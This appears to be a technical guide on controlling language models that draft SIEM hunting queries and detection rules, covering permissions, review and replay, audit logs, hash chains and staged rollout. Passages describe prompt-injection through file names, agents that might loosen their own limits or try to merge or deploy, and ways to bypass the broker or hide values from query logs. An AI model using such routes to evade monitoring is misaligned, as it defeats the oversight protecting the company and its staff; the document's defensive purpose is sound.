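An analyst who runs a faulty hunting query can notice the odd result, correct the query and run it again. A detection rule runs unattended, so it repeats a mistake until somebody investigates. A condition that is too broad fills other people's queue with alerts. If the condition is too narrow, the rule can miss attacks, and the lack of alerts looks the same as it would if there had been none.

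A new rule can also hide attacks by replacing a better one. Suppose an analyst asks a model to make a noisy rule quieter, and the model removes a condition that a colleague added after an incident. Alerts fall, so the change looks like a success. De La Cruz and colleagues leave rule deployment out of their query broker and say it should be governed separately, because it affects operations more than read-only hunting does.

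### Whose permissions a scheduled query uses

The requester and the case limit what a hunting query may read. Once the query becomes a standing rule, it no longer has a case, and its author may have left the company, so the data it can read depends on the identity the platform assigns to it.

Microsoft Sentinel saves an access token with each analytics rule, the older kind of detection rule, so the rule can still read its workspace after its creator loses access. An analyst who moves to another department may leave behind a rule that keeps searching sign-ins. Rules that query another organisation's workspace instead use the creator's own credentials and stop when that person loses access. At a company that monitors several customers, one resignation could therefore stop rules for all of them.

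Microsoft has recommended custom detections, a newer kind of rule, since October 2025, though analytics rules remain available. Microsoft's *Create custom detection rules* lists the roles a person needs to create one but does not name the account that runs it. A team can test whether a rule depends on its creator's access by creating a harmless rule from a test account, removing that account's access and checking whether the rule still raises alerts.

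Splunk runs a scheduled search on behalf of its owner. According to Splunk's *Manage orphaned knowledge objects*, the search stops if the owner's account no longer exists. Splunk checks for these searches daily by default, but it cannot detect owners removed through an outside sign-in system. An administrator can assign a new owner, which may give the search access to data it could not read before.

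Splunk Enterprise Security carries more risk because it relies on the `admin` user to run saved searches. If a model's draft is also owned by `admin`, it can search everything that `admin` can. Sharing the search may also expose its results to people with lesser roles. Splunk's *Set report permissions* warns that a shared report runs as its owner by default, so these people can see events from an index that only administrators may read.

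A safer owner is an account used only to run one group of rules, with read access only to the indexes those rules search. When juniormint asked about ownership in *Who do saved scheduled searches run as?*, a thread on Splunk's forum, another user similarly suggested creating a user with the intended role and making it the owner. That user added that a search with no owner runs as an internal system account. juniormint asked whether that account had "god access" and got no answer, which is a good reason not to leave the owner blank.

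### From proposal to live rule

Suppose the invented company wants an alert whenever somebody uses `schtasks`, a Windows command-line tool, to create a scheduled task. Its software deployment tool does this all day, so the model's draft leaves those tasks out:

```
DeviceProcessEvents
| where FileName =~ "schtasks.exe"
| where ProcessCommandLine contains "/create"
| where InitiatingProcessFileName !~ "deploy.exe"
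| project Timestamp, DeviceId, ReportId, DeviceName, AccountName
```

The model submits the query to a repository with a description and some tests:

```
purpose:      suspected malware
filters on:   program name, command line, name of the parent program
alert shows:  time, computer, account
excludes:     tasks that the deployment tool creates
misses:       tasks created through PowerShell
replaces:     nothing
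response:     alert only
tests:        two sample attacks, one software deployment
owner:        (an engineer fills this in)
review by:    April 2027
rollback:     switch off; no earlier version
```

The company withholds command lines from agents, but this rule only filters on them and leaves them out of the alert. The endpoint team, which owns the table, must still agree to that use. After that, the rule goes through six steps:

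| Step | Who does it | What blocks promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | The model opens a pull request | No stated purpose or known gaps; any change to the checks themselves |
| Check | Software in the repository | Invalid query, unapproved table, missing column, exposed password or failed test |
| Review | A named engineer who did not request the rule | An exclusion wider than its reason; lost coverage from a rule it replaces |
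| Replay | The engineer, on past logs and recorded attacks | A missed attack that the rule should catch; more alerts than the SOC has agreed to handle |
| Run silently | The deployment service, for 30 days | Failed runs, a missed test event, or far more matches than in replay |
| Enable | The deployment service, once the SOC manager accepts the workload | No owner, review date or tested rollback |

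The model needs an account that can propose changes but cannot merge or deploy them. Instructing the model not to merge is not enough, because coding agents often work with the full permissions of the engineer who runs them. The repository should require approval from a second person, and only the deployment service should hold Sentinel Contributor, the role Microsoft requires to create and edit analytics rules. De La Cruz and colleagues similarly limit coding agents to pull requests, which go through automated checks and human review.

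Some of the automated checks depend on the platform. Microsoft requires a custom detection on endpoint tables to return the time, device identifier and report identifier from the same event. A hunting query doesn't need to return these fields. If the company uses Sentinel's row scopes, the query must also return the scope column, or analysts with restricted access won't see the rule's alerts. Microsoft also won't run a rule continuously if its query contains a comment.

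Syntax checks remove few bad drafts. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* reports one configuration whose rules were all valid and convertible into SIEM queries. It counts separately how many rules matched the logic of a reference rule and how many were "newly discovered", meaning they had no counterpart in the reference set. A newly discovered rule may fill a real gap or may describe something that never happens, and a syntax check can't distinguish between the two.

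The reviewer also needs to know which existing rules overlap with the new one. *RuleGenie* (2025) tests models on this job by asking them for recommendations when a team adds a rule to an existing set. On Splunk rules, GPT-4o found every recommendation in the reference answers, but about a third of the recommendations it made were wrong. An engineer could review such a list, but the error rate is far too high for deleting rules automatically.

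### Tests that share the rule's mistake

The draft above recognises the deployment tool by its file name. If the same model writes the tests, they will probably include an event in which `deploy.exe` creates a task, and will pass if there is no alert. An intruder who renames a malicious program `deploy.exe` would also trigger no alert, but the test would not reveal this because it only confirms that the rule works as designed.

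A wrong fact can pass a test in the same way. If a test event contained the same misspelling as the PsExec query from Radah and colleagues, the query would match it but miss the real service. The researchers also found that when their model made a mistake in a query, its explanation usually repeated it, so asking the model to explain its rule is also a weak check.

Recorded attack data helps because its field values come from a real program rather than from the model. An engineer can carry out the attack in a lab, save the logs and run the rule on them. Better still, a colleague who has not seen the rule can carry out the attack in several ways, perhaps with a renamed program or through PowerShell. A second model might suggest variations, but it may have learned the same errors from the same public examples.

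*From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026) shows how far results can fall on attacks that played no part in writing the rules. Its system builds rules from fixed templates, without a language model. It produced a rule for each of the 16 simulated attacks that had got past an application's defences. The researchers then tested one set of its rules on 50 separate attack prompts:

- The first version, which searched only for keywords, caught none.
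- A version that also matched patterns caught 31 as a prototype and 30 in the finished engine, on synthetic logs.
- The same rules caught 15 in a real search platform.

The last drop is a good reason to replay rules in the SIEM that will run them.

Testing a rule on a few recorded attacks can't show how often it works. A rule that catches 60% of attacks would still catch every attack in a test of five about one time in 13.

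### Counting the alerts before anyone receives them

Suppose the company's computers record 20 million program starts a day, and the `schtasks` rule, without its exclusion, matches one harmless event in 200,000. Even at that low rate, it produces 100 false alerts a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes nearly 17 hours, or about two analysts' full shifts.

Each extra condition reduces the work and gives an intruder another way past the rule. These figures are invented, but an engineer can get real ones from a replay:

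| Condition | False alerts a day | Analyst time | What the condition may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| `schtasks` creates any task | 100 | 16 h 40 min | Tasks created by other means |
| ... and the deployment tool did not start it | 20 | 3 h 20 min | An intruder who controls or imitates that tool |
| ... and the computer is a server | 5 | 50 min | Tasks on staff laptops |
| ... and the task runs a program from a user's folder | 1 | 10 min | Malware saved anywhere else |

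If one real attack a month triggers the rule, the first version gives analysts about 3,000 false alerts for each real one, and the last gives them 30. The last version is also the most likely to miss the attack. The second or third may be a reasonable compromise, provided the exclusion identifies the deployment tool by its digital signature rather than its name. The SOC manager should choose the version, because their staff will read the alerts.

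A replay should cover at least 30 ordinary days, including the days when the company installs software updates. The engineer should withhold part of that period from the model. If the model is given September's false alerts and adds an exclusion for each, the rule will perform well on September's data, so the engineer needs the withheld data, such as August's, to test whether the exclusions work elsewhere. *RuleAutoPilot* (2026), which generates rules for network traffic, uses different harmless recordings for checking its rules and for measuring false alarms.

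Replay also helps when a model correctly flags something as unusual but wrongly calls it malicious. In *Trident* (2026), Google's Gemini wrote 13,998 rules from 4,307 malware samples. The researchers had Gemini write a rule for one behaviour that seemed suspicious but could also be innocent, then ran it on every harmless sample from the same month, a test that a model's opinion of a single file doesn't allow.

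During a replay, the model should receive only the number of matches, and the engineer can open the rows.

### Silent running, launch and rollback

Silent running means running the rule on live logs on its real schedule without sending anyone an alert. It can reveal problems that a replay misses, such as logs that arrive late or searches that don't run. By default, the Splunk scheduler may skip some runs when it is busy. The setting `realtime_schedule = false` in Splunk's *savedsearches.conf* prevents skipping but may let the search fall behind. To run a rule silently in Splunk, a team can leave out the alert action and save the matches to a separate index that few people can read.

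Custom detections are harder to test without raising alerts. When somebody saves one, Microsoft immediately runs it on the past 30 days of data. Without its exclusion, the `schtasks` rule would match about 3,000 events. Microsoft limits each run to 150 alerts, but that is still 25 hours of work, and a real attack may not be among them. These rules can also disable users, quarantine files or permanently delete email, so a badly written one could act on a month of harmless matches within minutes. The company should run the query through its own scheduler first, and turn on a new rule without any automatic responses.

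A rule that matches nothing in 30 days may be broken, so an administrator should create a harmless task each week as a test.

When the rule goes live, its owner becomes responsible for both its false alerts and its failures. Microsoft disables an analytics rule after repeated permanent failures, which can happen when somebody deletes a table or changes a function that the rule uses. It adds "AUTO DISABLED" to the rule's name, and SOC managers have to check the rule list for that label. A rule that times out never gets the label, because Microsoft treats timeouts as temporary, so the owner should also monitor failed runs.

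When a detection rule reaches its review date, someone should decide whether to keep it, and the rule should stay on until they do. If it lapsed automatically, nobody would notice, whereas a lapsed allowlist entry cuts off a tool's access and someone complains. Automatic expiry makes sense only for a rule with a short-lived purpose, such as watching for one attacker's known addresses.

To prepare for rollback, the team keeps the rule's previous version in the repository and practises restoring it. In Splunk, setting `disabled = true` stops a scheduled search without deleting its definition. If the new rule replaces an old one, both should run until the new one has caught everything the old one catches. De La Cruz and colleagues would stop a project that has no way to roll back. Rolling back a rule cannot recover permanently deleted email.

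### How well models write rules

The two most important measures of a finished rule are precision, the share of its alerts that are real attacks, and recall, the share of real attacks that it catches. Few evaluations report both for rules in a working SIEM, and the people who built a system have usually tested it themselves.

*Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (2025) comes closest to measuring both. It compares rules from an agent called ADÉ with rules that experts wrote for the email security company Sublime Security. The agent's rules matched fewer messages, including fewer known attacks, but raised far fewer known false alarms. One of the human rules, for malicious code hidden in image attachments, matched 276 messages, all real attacks.

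The researchers call the comparison somewhat "apples to oranges", because they gave ADÉ a single malicious email while the experts aimed to catch a whole type of attack. A SOC that asked a model for a rule after each incident would face the same problem, and could end up with hundreds of narrow rules, each good at catching a past attack.

The KQL test by Chakraborty and colleagues covered attacks on Linux, cloud platforms and Microsoft's Kubernetes service, which runs applications in the cloud. Although Microsoft ran the test, its purpose was to compare models from several companies, not to promote one tool. The agents did significantly better with tools for researching threats, so a team that gives a model only a prompt will probably get worse results.

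The evidence from Radah and colleagues is much thinner. Experts scored the queries for 12 prompts on a scale of 1 to 5, and the researchers' small model averaged 4.25 against 3.83 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Nobody measured how many attacks the queries caught. The published results also give the small model's untrained version high marks for queries that the text describes as invalid. Those marks are identical to the trained model's overall scores, so they are probably a copying error.

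Four of the 12 prompts were as simple as detecting a new user account. By comparison, *AVDA* (2026) tests models on 92 detections, just over a third of them in KQL. They average 286 lines, and the longest has 3,280. The researchers kept all 92 out of the examples that the models could look up. A company that tests a model on its own rules should do the same, because otherwise the model may retrieve the answer.

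### Elastic's published workflow

Elastic's *Supercharge Your SOC* describes how a coding agent wrote detection rules for an attack that used the text editor Notepad++. Elastic's logs already contained evidence of the attack. The agent traced which programs had started which, drafted two rules and tested them on data from a simulated attack. The rules matched several times. The agent then wrote a rule that requires three events in order, and limited the alerts for each computer.

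That limit reduces work without excluding any program, but it can hide a second attack on the same computer while the first alert is waiting. The demonstration also gives no count of false alerts, precision or recall. It shows that an agent can produce working rules quickly, but a match on simulated attack data would not be enough to pass the replay step.

The finished rules appeared directly in Elastic's security product. A company that wants the same speed with more control could have the agent send the rules to a repository instead. Elastic warns that these agents often have the full permissions of the person running them, including access to detection logic and response actions.

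The last rule in the demonstration calls a language model each time it runs and puts a summary in the alert, so text planted in a file name can reach a model before an analyst asks a question. A SOC can avoid this by letting the analyst request a summary separately.

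## Keeping an audit record that can reconstruct each query

Anyone can look up in the repository who changed a detection rule and when, but a hunting query runs once, and its only history is what the company's software recorded at the time. Suppose Maria Keller learns next spring that a colleague searched for the tasks her account had created, and she complains. By then the analyst may have left, and the provider may have withdrawn the model.

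The record should show an auditor who had no part in the case who asked for the search and why, what query the model wrote, what the broker changed and who approved the query. It should also show which query ran, what it returned and what the analyst did with the answer.

### The six stages

De La Cruz and colleagues divide this trail into six stages and list the evidence to record at each. The last column contains suggested additions that would help an auditor.

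| Stage | Evidence on their list | Worth adding |
|---|---|---|
| Request | User, role, objective, time window, source, case | The reason in the analyst's own words |
| Grounding | Which schemas, templates, procedures and threat intelligence the model received | The version of each |
| Generation | Draft query, parameters, assumptions, explanation | Model version, prompt version, failed drafts |
| Decision | Policy outcome, reason, approval, limits, any modified query | Policy version, approver's name, hash of the approved text |
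| Execution | Adapter, source, start time, duration, row count, errors | Exact text that ran, account, whether the result was complete |
| Disposition | Analyst's feedback, leads accepted or rejected, case notes | Where the results went, including any model |

They also list signs of failure for each stage, such as an outdated schema at grounding or a missing approval at the decision. These signs help a manager tell whether the problem is a bad draft, a failed control, or a tool that doesn't suit the analysts' work.

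Version numbers matter because the rules change. If the company tightens its approval policy in January, an auditor who applies the new rules to a search from the previous October could wrongly judge it a violation.

All six stages need the same request number. The stages can be days apart, so the software should add a new entry for each one and never edit an earlier entry.

Three audit controls in NIST's SP 800-53 apply here. Under AU-2, an organisation chooses which types of event to log and explains why they are enough to investigate an incident afterwards. AU-3 requires each record to show what happened, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and which people or other entities were involved. AU-12 requires the system to be able to generate those records.

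A broker should log refusals, expired approvals, emergency access and policy changes as well as completed queries. It should log its decision on a query before sending the query to the platform. If it can't write to the log, ordinary queries should wait.

### One search from request to case note

The complete record of the search for Keller's tasks might look like this:

The audit record for request R-3318 shows that J. Okafor, an analyst working on case INC-2047, submitted it at 13:38 on 15 October 2026. Okafor asked whether Maria Keller's account had created tasks on other servers, because it had created one on HQ-SQL-04 at 03:12 on 12 October.

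GROUNDING    13:39
  supplied   SecurityEvent schema v41; KQL guide v6; examples E-12, E-30
  template   none fits

GENERATION   13:39
  model      example-model, build 2026-08-14; prompt v17
  draft      full text saved; covers "last 7 days"; no output columns
  assumes    "mkeller" is her only account

The decision entry covers 13:40 to 14:00. Policy v12 required escalation because the case does not name this account. The query's period was changed to 8-14 October, and its output columns were named. R. Lindqvist approved the query at 14:00 for one run within 24 hours, and the entry includes the text hash (9f3c...).

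EXECUTION    14:02
  ran        text hash 9f3c..., as soc-broker-read, on the data lake
  returned   14 rows, complete; 1.4 TB scanned

DISPOSITION  16:20
  finding    12 tasks match the backup schedule; 2 on FIN-FS-02 do not
  next       14 rows saved to the case file; no model received them
```

The two matching hashes show that the broker ran the approved text. The record also shows that nobody checked the assumption about Keller's accounts.

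The broker saves the full draft because a model may produce a different one even with the same settings. These settings include temperature and seed, which affect how much a model's answers vary. Microsoft has published a schema for recording what AI agents do, and it has fields for them.

The model's explanation belongs in the record too, as one of its outputs. The explanation doesn't prove why the model wrote the query, because the model generates it the same way it generates the draft query. The same caution applies to the "thought process" field in Microsoft's schema.

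The grounding entry is better evidence because it records the material the model received. An engineer can remove one example from the prompt, run the edited prompt several times and see whether the drafts change.

### What the platforms record

A broker's log can't show a query that bypassed the broker. A faulty broker could also log one query and run another. The auditor therefore needs a second record from the platform that ran the search.

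Several Microsoft and Splunk logs can help, though they differ in what they capture:

| Log | Query text | Calling tool | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Monitor query log | Yes | Name of the application | Account that started the query |
| Sentinel data lake, KQL queries | Yes | Interface | Account |
| Sentinel data lake, MCP tool runs | Not in Microsoft's sample query | Name of the tool | Account |
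| Splunk audit index | Yes | Label on searches from the MCP server | User name |
| Splunk add-on for MCP messages | If the tool call contains it | Yes | Not necessarily |

When a query runs under a service identity, only the broker's record links it to Okafor. A Splunk user name can also be misleading, because some administrators can create a token in anyone's name.

The Azure Monitor log covers queries in Log Analytics, including the older Sentinel workspaces. It also records how many rows each query returned and how much data it read. The log is off by default, so a company that first looks for it after an incident may find nothing. Once the log is on, Microsoft advises waiting about five minutes for new queries to appear.

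Microsoft logs these queries only when they run in a "user context". It excludes scheduled runs of alert rules and queries between Azure services. Queries from a broker that uses a service identity might therefore be missing, so the company should check with a test query before relying on the log.

Microsoft's documentation is also inconsistent about whether searches from Defender's advanced hunting page are audited. The guide to auditing Sentinel excludes them, but the page on query auditing lists advanced hunting among the applications that can appear in the audit records. Running a test query from the advanced hunting page would show whether it is recorded.

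Activity in the data lake goes to a separate log, the audit log in Purview, Microsoft's compliance service. *Microsoft Sentinel Platform* (Lowe, 2025) gives sample searches of this log. The search for KQL queries displays the user, interface, query and number of rows, while the search for MCP tools displays the user and the tool's name but no query text. A team should check whether one agent call creates both kinds of event, and whether anything in the events links them.

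Splunk records the search text, user, time range and outcome of each search. According to Radidiya, searches through the MCP server also carry a label that identifies their source. An auditor can use this label to separate an agent's searches from those the same analyst typed by hand.

Splunk's *About structured audit trail logs* describes a newer log format that adds the user's roles, a session number and an identifier for tracing one request across several systems. The old and new formats are both active by default, so an auditor who counts events without choosing one format may count some twice.

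An audit record can also include the messages between a model and its tools. In *When AI Tools Turn Against You*, Soto introduces a Splunk add-on that records these messages and shows it capturing database queries sent through an MCP server. These records can reveal calls that never became searches. But someone has to set up the capture for each server, so it will miss any server an analyst has installed privately.

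None of this reliably records which model wrote the query. Microsoft says the model behind a Sentinel MCP call depends on the client application. Its schema for agents has fields for the model's name, the user and the tool, but all three are optional. The broker or the client has to supply the model version.

### Matching the broker's log to the platform's log

The two logs need a value in common. Splunk gives each search an ID, and a post on Splunk Community lists `search_id` among the fields of the raw audit entries. In an example from Splunk, the MCP server's log also contains this ID, along with the full query and the number of results. If the broker saves the ID, an auditor can match the entries directly.

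For KQL, the broker can put the request number in a comment at the top of the query:

```
// request R-3318
```

It should add the comment before it asks for approval, so that the hash covers it. If the company copies both logs into a separate audit workspace, this query finds every search on 15 October whose request number is missing or isn't in the broker's log:

```
PlatformRuns
| where Timestamp >= datetime(2026-10-15)
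    and Timestamp < datetime(2026-10-16)
| extend RequestId = extract(@"// request (R-\d+)", 1, QueryText)
| join kind=leftanti BrokerRuns on RequestId
| project Timestamp, Account, Interface, QueryText
```

The `leftanti` join keeps only the rows from the first table that have no match in the second. Many of these unmatched queries will be legitimate, because hunters still search by hand. An unmatched query from the broker's own account is much more serious, since that account should never run anything without a request. An unmatched query from an AI client suggests somebody has connected an assistant directly to the logs.

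The auditor should also look for searches that the broker recorded but the platform didn't, since these may mean the platform's logging has stopped.

A matching request number isn't enough, as this invented example shows:

| | Broker's log, 14:02 | Platform's log, 14:02 | Platform's log, 14:09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | soc-broker-read | soc-broker-read | soc-broker-read |
| Request | R-3318 | R-3318 | R-3318 |
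| Filter on "mkeller" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rows returned | 14 | 14 | 2,180 |

The join flags neither search, because both carry a real request number. But Lindqvist approved only one run, and the second search covers every account. It also returned more than the broker's limit of 1,000 rows, so it probably didn't go through the broker.

Most likely, someone with the account's credentials copied the approved query, deleted a line and ran it directly. It may have been an engineer fixing a fault, but the company still has to find out who did it and change the credentials. The daily comparison should therefore check each query's text, number of runs and row count as well as its request number.

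Comparing the text is harder when the query log hides values. If a KQL author puts the letter `h` before a quoted value, Microsoft obscures that value in the log. This is useful for passwords, but it also lets an analyst who searches by hand for `h"mkeller"` keep Keller's name out of the log. The auditor's sample should therefore include queries with hidden values.

### Making changes to the record visible

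An administrator who ran the 14:09 search might edit the log to hide it. A hash chain makes such an edit detectable by calculating each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

```
h_i = H(h_(i-1), r_i)
```

Here `r_i` is entry number i, `H` is the hash function, and `h_0` is a fixed starting value. If somebody alters the second entry in a five-entry log, its stored hash no longer matches. If they recalculate that hash, the third entry's hash no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

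Someone who controls the whole log can recalculate every hash from the second entry onward. Deleting the last two entries is even simpler, because the remaining three still form a valid chain. The company can detect both attacks by regularly copying the latest hash and the number of entries to a place that the log's administrators can't change.

With hourly copies, entries written since the last copy can still disappear unnoticed. An extra copy after each use of emergency access would protect the entries that somebody is most likely to want to remove. The chain can't reveal that the broker failed to write an entry, so the comparison with the platform's log is still necessary.

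NIST's control AU-9 requires organisations to protect audit records and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion. Its optional enhancements include write-once storage, a separate system for the records, and limits on which privileged users may manage logging.

By default, Splunk keeps its audit index, and a log file of the same events, on the machine it is auditing. Someone with full control of that machine could presumably alter both, so the company should forward the events to another system as they occur.

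Azure can send its query log to another workspace in the same subscription, to a storage account, or outside Azure. A second workspace gives little protection if the same administrator controls the subscription. A better destination is storage that blocks changes and deletions until a set date and is managed by someone who doesn't run the SIEM or the broker.

Anyone who can turn logging off can hide their queries without altering old entries. To detect this, the company can run a harmless query every hour and raise an alarm if it is missing from either log.

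### Access and retention

The audit record is itself a sensitive log. The entry for R-3318 names Keller and records why an analyst was looking at her account. An intruder who read the audit record would learn which accounts the SOC was watching. Queries can also contain secrets. For example, an analyst searching the logs for a stolen password may type it into a filter.

If the company sends the query log to the workspace that analysts already search, every colleague with access to it, and their agents, may be able to read about the Keller investigation. The log should go elsewhere, and its table should stay off the model's allowlist.

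Microsoft restricts the Purview audit log to people with one of two audit roles, which global administrators receive automatically. But Lowe explains that the same events also appear in `CloudAppEvents`, a table in advanced hunting. Anyone allowed to search that table could see colleagues' queries without holding an audit role.

The SOC manager usually needs only counts, costs and policy outcomes, while the auditor needs the question, the reason for it and the query. The system should log each time someone reads either set of information, because people can also browse the audit log to find out about a colleague.

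For most searches, the record should store the row count and a hash of the rows instead of a second copy of the results. The analyst can save the rows that support a finding to the case file, where they will remain after the SIEM deletes the originals. The hash lets an auditor check that nobody has changed the saved copy.

Twelve months is a reasonable starting point for retention. That is long enough to reveal someone who takes a little data every day. A company would struggle to justify keeping the records much longer under the GDPR, which doesn't allow personal data to be kept for longer than necessary. It can keep records about an open case or complaint until the matter closes.

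The platform's log may not last that long. Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026) gives a limit of 180 days for Purview audit data, or 365 days with Microsoft's E5 licence. If the broker's log lasts a year and the platform's only six months, nobody can compare the two for the older half of the year. The company should save the result of each daily comparison, or export the platform's log before it expires.

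Deleting old entries would normally break the hash chain. The simplest solution is to start a new chain each month, delete a whole month at a time, and keep only that month's final hash.

### When the EU AI Act requires logs

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

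A tool that only drafts security queries will probably not count as high-risk. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure, but recital 55 excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity. Annex III also includes AI intended to monitor and evaluate the behaviour of employees. If the company let managers use the query tool to find out who signs in late, it could bring the tool into that category and take on the duties of a provider under Article 25.

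The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the duties for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers will apply from 2 August 2028. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

### Reviewing the log

A complete log is of little use if nobody reads it. NIST's control AU-6 requires an organisation to review its audit records at a frequency it chooses, look for inappropriate or unusual activity, and report what it finds. The SOC manager can follow up failed queries and rising costs, but the auditor outside the team should decide whether a search was justified.

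A random sample can estimate how often things go wrong, but it will often miss rare abuse. At 300 drafts a day, the company produces 9,000 a month. If ten of them are unjustified searches about colleagues, a random sample of 300 has only about a 29% chance of including at least one, and reading the sample takes 20 hours at four minutes per draft.

The auditor could instead read 60 random records, which takes four hours, and then every record that fits a worrying pattern:

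| Pattern | Possible innocent explanation | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| A search about someone in the requester's own team | An intruder took over that colleague's account | Whether an alert named the account first |
| The same person appears in several unrelated cases | An administrator whose account touches many systems | Whether the reasons differ, or somebody copied them |
| A refusal, then approval from someone else | The requester narrowed the search | What changed between the two requests |
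| Approvals within a few seconds | Repeated runs of a familiar query | Whether the approver opened the request |
| Results with no case note | The analyst was called away | Whether anybody exported the rows |
| A role added shortly before a search and removed after it | Planned maintenance | Who made both changes |

An auditor can't detect the last pattern from the query logs alone, because the search was within the person's permissions. Splunk records an account's old and new roles when an administrator changes them, so the auditor can connect the role change to the search.

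The auditor should choose the random records after the month ends, so nobody can predict them. Some should come from the platform's log, because searches that bypassed the broker won't appear in the broker's log. Others should be searches that the broker classified as naming nobody, in case it mislabelled some, as FBI staff did.

Ready-made audit queries need checking too. One from Microsoft reports any search whose text contains the name of a sensitive table, so it would miss a search that reached the table through a wildcard or a saved function. Another sample is meant to list the users with the heaviest searches, but it groups them by application, so it returns only one analyst if they all use the same client.

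The auditor should ask about a suspicious pattern, since it will often have an innocent explanation. If a search about a colleague still looks unjustified after that, the auditor should report it outside the SOC, because the SOC manager may have requested it.

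## Testing the controls and widening access in stages

The audit log shows only how the controls handled requests that people made. If nobody asked for a closed table last month, the log can't show whether the broker would have refused. To find out, the company has to send unsafe requests on purpose, and it should start before the broker can reach any real logs.

### Five stages of access

De La Cruz and colleagues propose five stages, with a review board deciding whether the project may move from one to the next. They list stop conditions for the whole project. The last column puts these conditions, and some triggers from their risk register, at the stage where a team would probably first encounter them.

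| Stage | Access | Evidence the board reviews | What halts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Offline review | Invented data and stand-ins for the log platforms | Design, data boundaries, source list, templates, policy file | Unresolved privacy concerns |
| 1. Controlled trial | A test system with approved templates and no live logs | Schema checks, blocked unsafe queries, prompt-injection tests | Excessive privileges, an exposed secret, or the ability to write to live systems |
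| 2. Supervised live reading | Limited live logs, read-only, with analysts checking the results | Audit logs, analysts' ratings, timings, false positives, costs | Missing audit logs, unstable costs, or a withheld field in the results |
| 3. Production | Approved analysts, within budgets | Reliability, cost per search, attempts to bypass policy, contribution to real incidents | No working way to roll back |
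| 4. Model-proposed changes | A repository where coding agents may propose changes to templates, tests and policy | Share of proposals that pass the checks, reviewers' decisions, readiness to roll back | An agent's attempt to merge, deploy or read a secret |

Model-proposed changes come last because they can loosen the model's own limits. An agent might suggest raising the row limit from 1,000 to 10,000 to reduce refusals, and only tested checks and an attentive reviewer would stop the change.

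De La Cruz and colleagues don't say how long each stage should last. It makes sense to measure stages in queries rather than weeks. If analysts run 30 brokered queries a day, they will run 600 in 20 working days, which is enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a fault that affects one query in 200.

Six national cyber agencies would stop earlier. They advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). TechInformed reads this less strictly, as advice to start with such tasks before expanding autonomy. Searching privileged telemetry is hard to call non-sensitive, so on the strict reading an agent that investigates alone would never reach live logs. A company that goes further should at least record why, and who accepted the risk.

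### The three offline targets

Before allowing any reads of live logs, De La Cruz and colleagues want at least 95% of queries to be valid for the schema, all queries to have the required time filters, and the broker to block every unsafe request that testers plant. They say passing these tests supports a controlled pilot but doesn't show that the broker works in a live SOC.

The 95% target is demanding but realistic. NL2KQL reached 96%, and 88% of the constrained queries in *Toward Autonomous SOC Operations* ran unmodified, though that is a looser measure. Of the three targets, this one matters least for safety, because a query that names a missing column usually fails and harms nobody. The target does not cover valid queries that search for the wrong server name and find nothing.

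The company therefore also needs a target for the share of test questions on which the draft finds an event that testers know is in the logs. In the earlier example of 100 servers, one in 21 empty results is wrong if drafts find 80% of the intruder's tasks, and one in 81 is wrong if they find 95%. The company might accept 80% for analysts who read KQL and check each draft, and require 95% before novices may use free-form drafts. These thresholds are judgments, and a company with more to lose from a missed intrusion should set them higher.

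The time-filter target should apply to the queries that run, since the broker can add a filter that the model omitted. Any failure is then a software fault for an engineer to fix. A filter counts as missing if an `or` cancels it.

A broker that refuses every request would meet the blocking target, so testers should pair each unsafe request with a closely matching legitimate one. For example, they could submit the same search for Maria Keller's tasks in a case that names her and, without approval, in a case that doesn't. The broker must run the first search and hold the second.

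### What a perfect score leaves open

Suppose the broker blocks all 100 unsafe requests in the test. If its true failure rate were 3%, it would still get a perfect score about one time in 20. Statisticians find the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence by solving this equation, where *p* is the failure rate and *n* the number of independent tests:

```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05        which gives p ≈ 3/n

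n = 100      p ≈ 3%
n = 300      p ≈ 1%
```

The shortcut is common in medicine. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials in which no patient was harmed, but also tells researchers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm. A tester who checks only for a refusal message could miss a query that ran before the message appeared, so the tester should also check the platform's log to confirm that nothing ran.

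Scores short of perfect need a range too. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show that the usual formula for error bars works badly on small tests and gives a perfect score no error bar. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval. By that method, 95 valid drafts out of 100 are consistent with a true rate of 89% to 98%. To show that the true rate is at least 95%, the company would need about 293 valid drafts out of 300, or a perfect score on a test of 100.

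All this assumes that the tests are independent, and rewording one unsafe request ten times does not produce ten independent tests. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on school mathematics problems. Scores on 100 problems from 100 different templates varied with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. When the 100 problems were ten variants of each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. A standard formula gives a rough idea of how many independent tests a set is worth:

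```
independent tests ≈ n / (1 + (m - 1) × r)
```

Here *m* is the number of variants of each request and *r* is how alike their results are, from 0 to 1. Qiu estimated *r* at 0.74, so 100 problems in groups of ten gave about as much information as 13 independent ones. If unsafe requests behaved similarly, a failure rate of about 21% would still be plausible after a perfect score on 100 of them grouped the same way. Unsafe requests may behave differently, but the company should still collect different kinds of attack before it collects more wordings. One attack might reach a closed table through a wildcard, another through a saved function, and another through an edit to a query after approval.

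Real attackers look for what the testers forgot and try it repeatedly, rather than choosing at random from the test set. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In CAISI's *Technical Blog*, US government evaluators report that the best existing attack on an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, worked 11% of the time, while one they developed for that model worked 81% of the time.

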